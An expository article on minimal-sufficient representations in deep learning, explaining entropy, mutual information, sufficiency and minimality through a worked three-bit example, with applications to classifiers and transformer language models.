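# Minimal-Sufficient Representations: Definition, Estimation and Approximation in Deep Learning

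## Background: representations and the information they carry

In machine learning, a representation is what a model computes from an input on the way to an answer. A neural network that classifies photographs passes the pixels through a series of layers, and each layer outputs a list of numbers, its activations, for the next layer. Each list is a representation of the photograph. A representation is minimal-sufficient for a target, such as the label "dog", when it keeps all the information in the photograph that predicts the label and as little else as possible.

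*To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023), a review of information theory in representation learning, notes that most of the variability in an input is unrelated to the output. A photograph of a dog, for example, also records the weather, the lawn, the tilt of the camera and the noise of its sensor. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (Achille and Soatto, 2017) gives two reasons for leaving irrelevant information out of a representation. Doing so simplifies the classifier's job and prevents it from overfitting to accidental links between irrelevant details and training labels, such as a lawn appearing under every dog. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) also invokes Occam's razor, the preference for the simpler of two adequate accounts.

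The evidence that keeping less information about the input improves accuracy is mixed. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) compares how much information a layer keeps about the input with validation accuracy at the end of training, across random initialisations and regularisation settings. The rank correlation is negative for some architectures and datasets, meaning that keeping less goes with better accuracy, and positive for others, with magnitudes above 0.5 in both directions.

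### Inputs, targets and encoders

X denotes the input, Y the target and Z the representation, which much of the literature calls T. In the photograph case, X is the array of pixels, Y is one of a fixed set of labels, and Z is the activations of one chosen layer. All three are random variables because the photograph is drawn at random from some source.

The encoder is the map from X to Z. A deterministic encoder is a function, Z = f(X), so the same photograph always produces the same activations, as in a trained network with fixed weights and no added noise. A random encoder can produce a different Z each time it receives the same input, and a conditional distribution p(z|x) describes it. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) writes such an encoder as z = f(x, ε), where f is a deterministic function and ε is Gaussian noise. Dropout also makes a layer random, by setting randomly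 chosen units to zero during training. A deterministic encoder is the special case in which p(z|x) puts all its probability on a single point, so the same notation covers both kinds. However, with a deterministic encoder and a continuous input, the information that Z carries about X can be infinite.

Whichever kind it is, the encoder sees the photograph and never the label. In symbols, p(z|x,y) = p(z|x), or as a diagram

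Y – X – Z

which mathematicians call a Markov chain: given the variable in the middle, the two at the ends are independent. This can look odd at first, since training uses labels. But the labels act on the weights. Once training has stopped, the activations for a new photograph depend on that photograph alone, plus any noise. The chain also means that the joint distribution factors as p(x,y) p(z|x). The data supply p(x,y), so the encoder is the only thing left to choose.

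Successive layers usually extend the chain to Y – X – Z₁ – Z₂ and so on, because each layer computes its output from the one before. Achille and Soatto point out that in residual networks, where skip connections carry activations past some layers, the individual layers need not form a chain, though the blocks that contain them still do.

### A three-bit example

This example is small enough to work out by hand. Let X be three fair, independent bits (a, b, c). The target Y is a copy of a that noise flips with probability 0.1. The eight possible inputs are equally likely, and Y is also a fair bit.

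The bit a stands for the dog, b and c stand for the lawn and the weather, and the flips stand for labelling mistakes. Bits b and c are nuisances because they affect the input but are independent of the target. The link from a to Y is a binary symmetric channel. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* uses a channel with the same noise level to model a disk drive that gets one bit in ten wrong.

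### The measures

Most of the quantities below go back to Claude Shannon. The formulas follow Polyanskiy and Wu's textbook *Information Theory* (2023) and are for variables with finitely many values, so they need only sums. U and V stand for any two variables. Logarithms to base 2 give bits, and natural logarithms give nats, the unit deep learning software usually uses to report losses. One bit is about 0.693 nats.

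**Entropy** is the uncertainty in a variable before anyone observes it.

H(U) = Σ p(u) log 1/p(u)

The entropy H(U) is zero when U is constant and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of possible values, when all values are equally likely. Measured in bits, it is also a lower bound on the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to determine U, and the smallest achievable average is at most H(U) + 1. In the example, asking whether a, b and c each equal 1 determines X in three questions, and H(X) = log₂ 8 = 3 bits. H(Y) is 1 bit. For continuous variables, the substitute is differential entropy, which lacks several of these properties.

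**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty about one variable that remains, on average, after observing another.

H(V|U) = Σ p(u,v) log 1/p(v|u)

Someone who knows all three bits of X is still unsure about Y only because of the flip, so

H(Y|X) = 0.1 log₂ 10 + 0.9 log₂ (10/9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits.

Observing one variable never increases the uncertainty about another on average, but a particular observed value can. For example, let U be 1 if at least one of two fair coins lands heads, and 0 otherwise. U is 1 with probability 3/4, so its entropy is 0.811 bits. Learning that the first coin landed tails raises the uncertainty about U to 1 bit, while learning that it landed heads removes the uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits, which is less than the original 0.811.

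**Kullback-Leibler divergence** measures how much a distribution P differs from a reference distribution Q.

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(u) log P(u)/Q(u)

D(P‖Q) is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q coincide. It is not a distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin that always lands heads, D(P‖Q) is infinite and D(Q‖P) is one bit. The values differ because a single tail proves that the coin is not Q, while no run of heads, however long, proves that it is not P.

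**Mutual information** is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Formally, it is the divergence between the variables' joint distribution and the one they would have if they were independent.

I(U;V) = D( p(u,v) ‖ p(u)p(v) ) = Σ p(u,v) log [ p(u,v) / (p(u)p(v)) ]

With finitely many values this equals H(V) − H(V|U), and also H(U) − H(U|V), so it does not matter which variable comes first. It is zero exactly when U and V are independent, and it cannot exceed the entropy of either one. Unlike a correlation coefficient it picks up dependence of any form and does not need numerical variables. For the example,

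I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

The divergence formula gives the same number. The bit a agrees with Y with probability 0.9. The two agreeing pairs have probability 0.45 each and the two disagreeing pairs 0.05 each, whereas under independence all four would have probability 0.25. The divergence is therefore 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits. So only about half a bit of the three bits in X is information about Y, and knowing Y leaves 2.469 bits of uncertainty about X.

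A third form of I(X;Z), useful for random encoders, is the average of D( p(z|x) ‖ p(z) ) over inputs x. It measures how much, on average, the distribution of Z for a particular input differs from the overall distribution of Z. If every photograph led to the same distribution of activations, Z would carry no information about the input.

**Conditional mutual information** is how much U reduces uncertainty about V for someone who already has a third variable, W.

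I(U;V|W) = Σ p(w) I(U;V|W=w) = H(V|W) − H(V|U,W)

The conditional mutual information I(U;V|W) is zero exactly when U – W – V is a Markov chain, so Y – X – Z is a Markov chain exactly when I(Y;Z|X) = 0.

**Cross-entropy** is the average cost, in bits or nats, of predicting with Q when outcomes actually follow P.

H(P,Q) = Σ P(u) log 1/Q(u) = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

Since the divergence is never negative, the cost is lowest when Q equals P, and then it equals the entropy. This is the loss that most classifiers minimise. If the classifier reads Z and assigns probabilities q(y|z) to the labels, its expected loss is H(Y|Z) plus the average divergence between the true p(y|z) and q(y|z). The loss is therefore never below H(Y|Z), which gives

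I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) − cross-entropy.

H(Y) does not depend on the classifier, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the information that Z carries about the target. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) draws this connection between ordinary supervised training and mutual information. The paper takes the expectation over the empirical distribution of the training set, so the bound applies to those examples, and a low training loss alone does not extend it to new ones.

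The guarantee can also be loose. Suppose a classifier for the three-bit example reads a and gives probability 0.9 to Y = a. Its loss is 0.469 bits, the lowest possible, and the bound equals the true information, 0.531 bits. A classifier that gives probability 0.99 to Y = a makes the same guesses, but its loss is 0.677 bits, so the bound falls to 0.323 bits even though a carries the same information about Y. The extra 0.208 bits of loss are the divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's.

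### Three properties

The **chain rule** splits the information in a pair of variables into what one of them contributes and what the other adds to it.

I(U,V;W) = I(U;W) + I(V;W|U)

Entropy has a rule of the same form, H(U,V) = H(U) + H(V|U). In the example, I(X;Y) = I(a;Y) + I(b,c;Y|a) = 0.531 + 0, because b and c add no information about Y once a is known.

The **data processing inequality** follows from the chain rule in two lines. Expand the information that X and Z together carry about Y in both orders:

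I(X,Z;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(Z;Y|X) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z)

The chain Y – X – Z makes I(Z;Y|X) zero, which leaves

I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z), and hence I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

An encoder cannot add information about the target that the input did not contain. The amount it loses is I(X;Y|Z), and the representation Z is sufficient when this loss is zero. By the same argument, the information that a chain of layers carries about the target, and about the input, can only fall or stay level with depth.

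Suppose a noisy encoder in the three-bit example copies a into Z but flips it with probability 0.2, independently of the flips in Y. Then I(X;Z) = 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits. Z and Y disagree when exactly one of the two flips happens, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26, so I(Z;Y) = 1 − 0.827 = 0.173 bits. The encoder loses the other 0.358 of the 0.531 bits that X carries about Y, and no later layer that receives only Z can recover them.

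**Invariance under invertible maps** comes from applying the inequality twice. If f is one-to-one, then f(U) is a processed version of U and U is a processed version of f(U), so neither can carry less about V than the other:

I(f(U);V) = I(U;V)

Rescaling a layer's activations by a nonzero factor, or permuting its units, does not change mutual information. Encrypting every photograph with one fixed key does not change it either, even though the dogs would become unrecognisable to any ordinary classifier. Achille and Soatto note that a representation with ideal information content is therefore never unique, because any invertible relabelling of it is equally good.

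The three-bit example can be changed into a small version of the encryption case. Suppose we replace (a, b, c) with (a⊕b, b, c), where a⊕b is 0 if the two bits agree and 1 if they differ. The map is invertible, since a = (a⊕b)⊕b, so the new triple still carries the full 0.531 bits about Y. Yet a⊕b, b and c are each independent of Y. The information appears only when we combine a⊕b and b, so I(b;Y) = 0 while I(a⊕b;Y|b) = 0.531. Mutual information measures what an unrestricted reader could extract from a representation, however hard it is to extract.

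## Sufficiency: keeping everything that predicts the target

Sufficiency is older than information theory. In the early 1920s the statistician Ronald Fisher asked when a summary of some data is as good as the data themselves for estimating an unknown quantity. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ and we toss it n times. A particular sequence x containing t heads has probability

p(x; θ) = θᵗ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ

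The order of the tosses does not appear in the formula. If three tosses gave two heads, then HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 1/3, whatever θ is, so the order tells us nothing more about the coin. The number of heads is a sufficient statistic for θ. In general, a summary T(x) is sufficient when the probability of the data factorises as

p(x; θ) = g(T(x), θ) h(x)

where h does not involve θ. For the coin, g is the whole expression and h is 1.

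In representation learning the unknown quantity is the target Y, which varies from one photograph to the next, whereas θ is the same for every toss. We can define both kinds of sufficiency in terms of information if we put a prior distribution on θ, which makes it random. T is then sufficient for θ if, under every possible prior, it carries as much information about θ as the full data do. Sufficiency for Y, by contrast, is defined for a single joint distribution p(x,y), the one the data come from.

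### Three equivalent definitions

Let Z be a representation of X, so that Y – X – Z is a Markov chain, and let I(X;Y) be finite, as it always is when Y has finitely many values. Each of these statements then implies the others:

- **Conditional independence:** Y is independent of X given Z.
- **Equal information:** I(Z;Y) = I(X;Y).
- **Equal predictions:** p(y|z) = p(y|x) for every y, whenever x can produce z.

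Achille and Soatto define a sufficient representation by conditional independence or equal information, and *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) states the equivalence of the two as a proposition. The proof needs only the chain rule, which gave

I(X;Y) = I(Z;Y) + I(X;Y|Z).

The last term is zero exactly when Y and X are independent given Z, so conditional independence and equal information are the same condition. Both are also equivalent to equal predictions, p(y|x) = p(y|z). The encoder doesn't take the label as input, so p(y|x,z) = p(y|x). Conditional independence means that p(y|x,z) = p(y|z), and therefore p(y|x) = p(y|z). Conversely, if p(y|x) = p(y|z), then p(y|x,z) = p(y|z), which is conditional independence.

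The equal-predictions condition is the easiest to check. If two photographs produce the same z but have different probabilities of being labelled "dog", Z is not sufficient, because any classifier that uses only z must give both the same probability.

A representation is sufficient only if all inputs that can produce the same z have the same p(y|x). An encoder that adds Gaussian noise, like the one in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, can produce any z from any x. It can therefore be exactly sufficient only if p(y|x) is the same for every input, which means that the input does not predict the target at all. Otherwise, it can come close to sufficiency but not reach it.

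### The label probabilities

For any data distribution, the list of label probabilities given the input is a sufficient representation. Let π(x) be the list of probabilities p(y|x) for the K possible labels, and let Z = π(X). All inputs with π(x) = r have label probabilities r, so their average is also r. The label probabilities given Z = r are therefore r, which means Z satisfies the equal-predictions condition.

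A photograph with millions of pixel values can thus shrink to K numbers without losing any information about its label. If a classifier's output probabilities were exactly right, its output layer would be a sufficient representation. Grouping inputs with the same list of probabilities also gives the minimal sufficient representation. The most probable label alone is usually not sufficient. For example, it is the same for a photograph that people would call a dog 51% of the time and one they would call a dog 99% of the time.

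In the three-bit example, p(Y=1|x) is 0.9 when a = 1 and 0.1 when a = 0, so π(x) is a relabelling of a. The table shows how many bits of information about Y several representations contain.

| Z | I(Z;Y) | Sufficiency gap I(X;Y\|Z) | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = (a, b, c) | 0.531 | 0 | yes |
| (a, b) | 0.531 | 0 | yes |
| a | 0.531 | 0 | yes |
| a, flipped with probability 0.2 | 0.173 | 0.358 | no |
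| b | 0 | 0.531 | no |

The bit b is not sufficient because the inputs with b = 1 include some with a = 1 and some with a = 0, which call for different predictions of Y. Even a sufficient representation leaves some uncertainty about Y, since the best guess from all of X is still wrong one time in ten.

### Where exact sufficiency asks too little

The identity map, Z = X, is sufficient for every target without any learning, and so is any invertible map. *i-RevNet* (2018) describes an image network whose input can be recovered exactly from its last convolutional layer. The network matched the accuracy of ordinary residual networks of similar depth on the ImageNet image-classification benchmark. Because the architecture guarantees invertibility, that layer is sufficient for every target even before training, when the classifier on top of it does no better than chance.

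Language models appear to be in the same position. Most are transformers, networks that read a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a vector, or state, at each position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely give different states at the last token. The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the network's weights. With smooth activation functions, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by giving one setting of the weights that separates the prompts. Random initialisation therefore avoids the weights where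 the distance is zero with probability one, and gradient descent with step sizes below 1 does not move the weights into that set.

Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models, and they recovered prompts exactly from the states at all positions of a layer. Collisions can still occur when two vocabulary items have identical embeddings or when states are coarsely rounded. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers.

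The last-token state of even an untrained transformer is formally sufficient for anything that can be predicted from the prompt, but a simple classifier may still be unable to extract the answer from it.

### Changing the data or the target

Suppose that in training every dog stands on a lawn, so that b always equals a in the three-bit example. Then b is sufficient, and a network could drop a without losing any information about Y. If dogs later appear indoors, with b independent of a, b's information about Y falls from 0.531 bits to zero. This is covariate shift, in which the frequencies of the inputs change but p(y|x) does not.

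Exact sufficiency still holds under some covariate shifts. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) assumes that the new distribution puts no probability on inputs that were impossible in training. Under this condition, every input that can occur after the shift already satisfied p(y|x) = p(y|z) in training, and it still does. The lawn example violates the condition because indoor dogs never occurred in training.

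Approximate sufficiency is more fragile. Let b equal a in 99% of training cases rather than all of them, so that every combination of bits occurs. On the training distribution, b loses only 0.025 bits of information about Y, but it loses all 0.531 bits once a and b become independent. Inputs that share a value of b have different label probabilities, and p(y|b) averages these according to how often each input occurs, so it changes when the input frequencies change.

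Even when Z stays sufficient, a classifier trained on it can receive values of Z that were absent from its training data. *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift* (2022) proves that an encoder is optimal for generalising across domains exactly when it minimises the prediction risk and the set of possible Z values is the same in every domain. Learning such an encoder requires some knowledge of the target domains. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) studies a related requirement, that the label be independent of the data's environment given Z. Z can meet this requirement on the training data but not overall, for instance when the training environments vary too little.

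A representation can also stop being sufficient when the target changes. The bit a is sufficient for the dog label but carries no information about the lawn, which matters when people reuse a representation for other tasks. Less obviously, a representation can be sufficient for each of two targets but not for the pair. For example, let X be a fair bit, let Y₁ be another fair bit independent of X, and let Y₂ be 1 when X and Y₁ differ and 0 otherwise. Each target alone is independent of X, so a constant Z is sufficient for either. Together they determine X, so the constant loses one bit of information about the pair (Y₁, Y₂).

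### Approximate sufficiency and log-loss

Since trained encoders are rarely known to be sufficient, the useful quantity is the sufficiency gap. It has a second form as an average divergence:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X) = E[ D( p(y|x) ‖ p(y|z) ) ]

The average is over pairs (x, z). Conditional mutual information is defined by comparing p(y|x,z) with p(y|z), and under the Markov chain p(y|x,z) equals p(y|x). The gap is therefore the average increase in log-loss when y is predicted from z instead of x.

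For the copy of a with 20% flips, the loss is 0.116 bits when the copy is right and 1.324 bits when it is wrong. The average is 0.8 × 0.116 + 0.2 × 1.324 = 0.358 bits, matching the table. Nearly three quarters of this loss comes from the 20% of cases where the encoder flipped the bit.

The log-loss of a classifier q(y|z) is H(Y|Z) plus the classifier's own error in using Z, or head error. Since H(Y|Z) is H(Y|X) plus the sufficiency gap, the loss has three parts:

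log-loss = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y|Z) + E[ D( p(y|z) ‖ q(y|z) ) ]

*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) separates the three parts of the loss with a small example in which the target is a pair of independent fair bits. If the input contains only one of the bits and the encoder keeps it, the best possible loss is one bit, all of it H(Y|X). If the input contains both and the encoder drops one, the best possible loss is also one bit, all of it sufficiency gap. If the encoder keeps both bits but swaps their order, the gap is zero, but a head that predicts each bit from its own position does no better than chance, so its loss is two bits, all of it head error.

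*Loss-Shift Transfer via Bayes Quotients* (Sevetlidis, 2026) checks the formula on data with a known distribution. The input has a sign S and a level T with five values. The probability that Y = 1 runs from 0.55 to 0.95 across the levels when S is positive, and from 0.45 down to 0.05 when S is negative. The best guess therefore depends on S alone. A predictor using only S and one using the full input were both right 75% of the time, but their log-losses were 0.5624 and 0.5040 nats, respectively. The difference of 0.0584 nats closely matches the exact gap of 0.0585.

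With real data H(Y|X) is unknown. Both the gap and the head error are non-negative, so

I(X;Y|Z) ≤ log-loss on Z − H(Y|X),

but using this bound requires a value for H(Y|X), or at least a lower limit on it. Suppose a classifier on Z has a loss of 0.20 nats and the best model anyone has trained on the full input has a loss of 0.15. It is tempting to conclude that Z has lost at most 0.05 nats. The full-input model has its own error, however, and its loss is only an upper limit on H(Y|X). The table lists four situations that would all produce the same two measurements, in nats.

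| H(Y\|X) | Error of full-input model | Sufficiency gap | Head error on Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.18 |

Without further knowledge of H(Y|X), we can conclude only that the gap lies between 0 and 0.20 nats, because H(Y|X) cannot be negative for a discrete label. The difference of 0.05 is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the gap.

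Repeated labelling can provide an estimate of H(Y|X). CIFAR-10H is a dataset in which many people labelled each of 10,000 small photographs, and Sevetlidis used the label frequencies to estimate p(y|x). Their average entropy, 0.147 nats, is the estimate of H(Y|X). Predicting from the majority label alone gives a loss of 0.243 nats, so the gap of that representation is about 0.095 nats. A network trained on majority labels, then frozen and given a new head, had a loss of 0.936 nats, so its gap is at most 0.789 nats. This bound is very loose because any part of the 0.789 could be error from the head.

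### Summaries of a context

In language modelling, the target is the next token and the input is everything before it. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, published in November 2026, calls a summary S_t of the context predictively sufficient when

P(X_{t+1} | X_1, …, X_t) = P(X_{t+1} | S_t)

for every context that can occur. This is the equal-predictions condition with S_t in the role of Z.

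Chedid's example is close to Fisher's coin. One of two equally likely rules generates a whole sequence of As and Bs. The first rule produces A with probability 0.8 at every step, the second with probability 0.2. After AAB, the first rule is four times as likely as the second, so its probability is 0.8, and the probability that the next symbol is A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The answer is the same after ABA or BAA. If s is the number of As minus the number of Bs, the probability of the first rule is 4ˢ/(1 + 4ˢ), so s is a sufficient summary of a context of any length. This holds because the first rule produces A with the same probability that the second produces B. If the probabilities of A were 0.8 and 0.3, s would not be sufficient, but the probability of the first rule, also a single number, still would be.

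Attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different positions, outputs a weighted average of vectors called values. Under the assumptions that Chedid sets out, the weights are the probabilities that each position is the relevant source, and the average is the best estimate of the source's content in squared error. Whether the average is also sufficient depends on what the values encode. If each value is the next-token distribution given that source, such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) with weights 0.75 and 0.25, then the average, (0.65, 0.15, 0.20), is the correct next-token distribution and is therefore sufficient. But if the values are −1 and +1 with equal weights in one context, and the value is 0 with certainty in another, the average is 0 in both. It is then insufficient if the next token depends on whether the content was zero.

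The same split of log-loss applies in this setting. In Chedid's example, two equally likely contexts have next-token distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) but the same summary. The best prediction from that summary is (0.5, 0.5), and its expected log-loss is 0.368 nats higher than that of the best prediction from the full context. This equals the 0.531 bits lost by dropping *a* in the three-bit example. If the head outputs (0.6, 0.4) instead, it adds another 0.020 nats. Better training of the head can remove only this additional loss.

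If the last-token state of a real transformer identifies the whole prompt, as Nikolaou and colleagues prove, its sufficiency gap is exactly zero. The split then counts all excess loss as head error, even in an untrained network. The formula is correct, but it attributes the loss to the head even though the state may be too scrambled to decode in practice. Chedid's analysis is theoretical and leaves open whether trained attention layers meet its assumptions.

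Sufficiency can fail when the model cannot see the whole context. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, gives the smallest case, an environment that shows a random bit and then repeats it. A predictor whose memory drops the bit after the first step incurs one extra bit of log-loss, and further training cannot remove it while the memory rule stays fixed. In general, the unavoidable extra loss is the sum of the sufficiency gaps at each step. In Suwandi's setting, an agent's actions determine what it sees next, so it can reach histories that never occurred in training, and a zero gap on the training data does not guarantee a zero gap on those histories.

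Sufficiency for the next token is also a weaker requirement than sufficiency for all future tokens. Suppose the next token is certain to be a comma and the token after it repeats the first word of the text. A constant summary is sufficient for predicting the comma, but a model that carries only that summary forward cannot produce the repeated word. A transformer can still attend to the first word if it remains in the context window. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the term belief state for a summary that is sufficient for all future tokens, and *Computational Mechanics* proves that a process's causal states are sufficient for futures of every length.

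A task may not need sufficiency for the entire future. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *A Separation Principle for Control in the Age of Deep Learning*, note that deciding whether to steer a vehicle to the right does not require a model of how every surface in view reflects light. Their target is the quantity needed for control, so the summary does not have to predict every future pixel.

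## Minimality: keeping nothing else

A copy of the input is sufficient for every target, so sufficiency alone gives no reason to discard the lawn and the weather. *When sufficiency is insufficient* (2025), a paper on how neural circuits represent uncertainty, makes the same point about a "copycat" network, which merely passes its inputs through but can do as well on a task as a network that extracts what matters. Minimality rules out the copy. It has two definitions, which do not always agree.

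### Two definitions

The older definition comes from statistics. Lehmann and Scheffé (1950), in *Completeness, Similar Regions, and Unbiased Estimation*, wanted the sufficient statistic that simplifies a problem as far as possible, and called a sufficient statistic minimal if it is a function of every other sufficient statistic. For ten tosses of Fisher's coin, the total number of heads is minimal. The full sequence and the pair (heads in the first five tosses, heads in the last five) are also sufficient. The total can be computed from either, but the pair cannot be recovered from the total.

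*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves that the following definition is equivalent whenever a minimal statistic exists: a sufficient statistic is minimal if any further processing either destroys sufficiency or is invertible. For the coin, merging "four heads" with "five heads" would lose information about θ, but writing the total in Roman numerals would not.

Under the informational definition, a sufficient representation Z is minimal if it retains the least information I(X;Z) among all sufficient representations. Achille and Soatto use this definition, and it is what "minimal sufficient" means from here on. The definition also covers random encoders, whereas a statistic is always a function of the data.

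The order of the two requirements matters. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000), in *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, point out that minimising first and predicting second gives a trivial answer. The representation that retains least is a constant, so there are no alternatives left to compare on prediction.

### Grouping inputs by their predictions

Suppose X has finitely many values. Two inputs are in the same group when they have the same p(y|x) for every label y, and S is the group that contains X. S is a relabelling of π(X), the list of label probabilities, so it is sufficient.

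Now let Z be any sufficient representation, random or not, and suppose that two inputs x and x′ can both produce the same z. The equal-predictions condition gives

p(y|x) = p(y|z) = p(y|x′),

so x and x′ belong to the same group. Each z can therefore come from only one group, which means that S = g(Z) for some function g. S is a function of every sufficient representation, as Lehmann and Scheffé require.

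The same fact settles the informational definition. Since Z determines S, adding S to Z changes nothing, and the chain rule gives

I(X;Z) = I(X;Z,S) = I(X;S) + I(X;Z|S) = H(S) + I(X;Z|S) ≥ H(S).

The term I(X;S) equals H(S) because X determines S. S itself reaches the bound, so H(S) is the least information about the input that a sufficient representation can retain. Any other sufficient Z reaches it exactly when I(X;Z|S) = 0, that is, when the encoder's output depends on the input only through the input's group.

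In the three-bit example, S is a relabelling of a, so there are two equally likely groups and H(S) is 1 bit.

Several fields have arrived at this partition. *A Pair of Bayesian Network Structures has Undecidable Conditional Independencies* (2024) states that for discrete variables the vector of conditional probabilities is the minimal sufficient statistic, unique up to relabelling. It adds that processing X and appending the result leaves the minimal statistic unchanged. For instance, a photograph paired with a blurred copy has the same groups as the photograph alone. Shalizi and Crutchfield identify the groups with the "statistical relevance basis", which the philosopher of science Wesley Salmon devised to explain causation.

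For sequences, the inputs are histories and the groups are the causal states of the previous section. *Computational Mechanics* calls the entropy of these states the statistical complexity of a process and interprets it as the amount of memory the process stores. In Chedid's two-rule sequence, the contexts A and AAB are in the same group because each has one more A than B. A summary that records the numbers of As and Bs separately is sufficient but not minimal, because it distinguishes these two contexts.

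### The loss function decides what to merge

Under log-loss, a minimal representation merges two inputs exactly when they have equal label probabilities. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) derives the corresponding test for other losses. A representation that only has to support the best guess can merge inputs with dog probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95, which must stay separate under log-loss. In general, the minimal representation for a given loss groups inputs with the same optimal output: the most probable class for error counting, the conditional mean for squared error, and the full list of label probabilities for log-loss.

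A single coarsest grouping of inputs is guaranteed only if each input has a unique optimal output. If an input is a dog with probability exactly 0.5, either guess is optimal, so the input can join the "dog" group or the "not dog" group.

Sevetlidis's example uses the distribution from the previous section, where the input has a sign and one of five levels. The sign alone is 1 bit and is minimal for guessing. The sign and level together are log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits and are minimal for log-loss, since the ten combinations have ten different probabilities. Adding an irrelevant variable with seven values raises the total to 6.13 bits and leaves the best possible log-loss at 0.5038 nats. Classifiers trained on 10,000 examples averaged 0.5043 nats without the irrelevant variable and 0.5073 with it, because including it meant estimating 70 probabilities instead of 10. The difference of 0.003 is about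 the size of the reported margin on each figure and comes only from having finite data.

### Where the two definitions disagree

The definitions are equivalent for deterministic encoders and finitely many inputs. If Z = f(X), then I(X;Z|S) = H(Z|S), which is zero only when S determines Z. A sufficient Z that retains the least information is therefore a relabelling of S.

The informational and Lehmann-Scheffé definitions of minimality can disagree when the encoder adds noise. Suppose the encoder outputs a together with the result of an independent fair coin toss. This Z is sufficient and retains 1 bit about X, the least possible, so it is minimal in the informational sense. But it is not a function of a, so it is not minimal in the Lehmann-Scheffé sense.

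The informational definition ignores such noise because the noise carries no information about X. In Sevetlidis's experiment, the classifiers would have had the same difficulty if the seven-valued variable had come from the encoder's random numbers instead of the input, because the joint distribution of Z and Y would have been the same. A representation can therefore be minimal in the informational sense and still contain noise that slows learning when a classifier has limited data.

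With continuous inputs, the two definitions of minimality disagree in the opposite direction. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* proves that a Lehmann-Scheffé minimal statistic still retains the least information about the input, I(X;Z), but that a statistic retaining the least information need not be minimal. For example, given two independent measurements from a normal distribution with an unknown mean, their average is minimal sufficient for the mean, while the pair is sufficient but not minimal. I(X;Z) is infinite for both, so it does not distinguish them.

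The comparison fails when S itself varies continuously. If photographs fell into only a few groups, each with the same label probabilities throughout, H(S) would be finite even though the pixels were continuous, and the comparison would work.

### Information beyond the target

Retained information mixes what Z says about the target with everything else it says about the input. Expanding I(X,Y;Z) in both orders, and using the fact that the encoder never sees the label, separates the two:

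I(X;Z|Y) = I(X;Z) − I(Z;Y).

This is the information Z keeps about X that the value of the target Y does not account for. The table gives the amounts, in bits, for the three-bit example.

| Z | Sufficient? | Retained I(X;Z) | Predictive I(Z;Y) | Beyond the target I(X;Z\|Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| constant | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| a, flipped with probability 0.2 | no | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.105 |
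| a | yes | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| a and a coin toss | yes | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |
| (a, b) | yes | 2 | 0.531 | 1.469 |
| X = (a, b, c) | yes | 3 | 0.531 | 2.469 |

Even a, which is minimal sufficient, has 0.469 bits beyond the target, because the noisy label Y does not fully determine a. Armano (2025), in *Information flow in multilayer perceptrons*, describes H(Z|Y), which equals I(X;Z|Y) for a deterministic encoder, as irrelevant information that the encoder has not removed. The word "irrelevant" fits the bits b and c, but not the 0.469 bits in a. Flipping a at random lowers the 0.469 bits to 0.105 but also loses more than two thirds of the predictive information.

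Among sufficient representations, the smallest possible value is H(S) − I(X;Y) = H(S|Y), which is zero exactly when the label determines the group. If the target has two values and depends on the input, this happens only when the labels are noiseless. There are at least two groups and only two labels, so for the label to determine the group, each group must have its own label.

Targets with more values allow an exception. Suppose the label is a pair, the animal in the photograph and a tag chosen by a coin toss. The input determines the animal but is independent of the tag. The label also determines the animal, so the group S contains no information beyond the target, although one bit of the label is noise. *Notes on Information-Theoretic Privacy* (2015) gives the general form of this case, X = (X′, V) and Y = (Y′, V), where X′ and Y′ are independent given the shared part V. Here V is the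 animal.

*Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) describes a mechanical way to find the shared part. The method builds a graph with an edge between every input and label that can occur together, and V is the connected component that contains the pair (X, Y). In the three-bit example, every input can occur with both labels, so the graph has only one component. V is therefore constant and carries none of the 0.531 bits of mutual information between X and Y.

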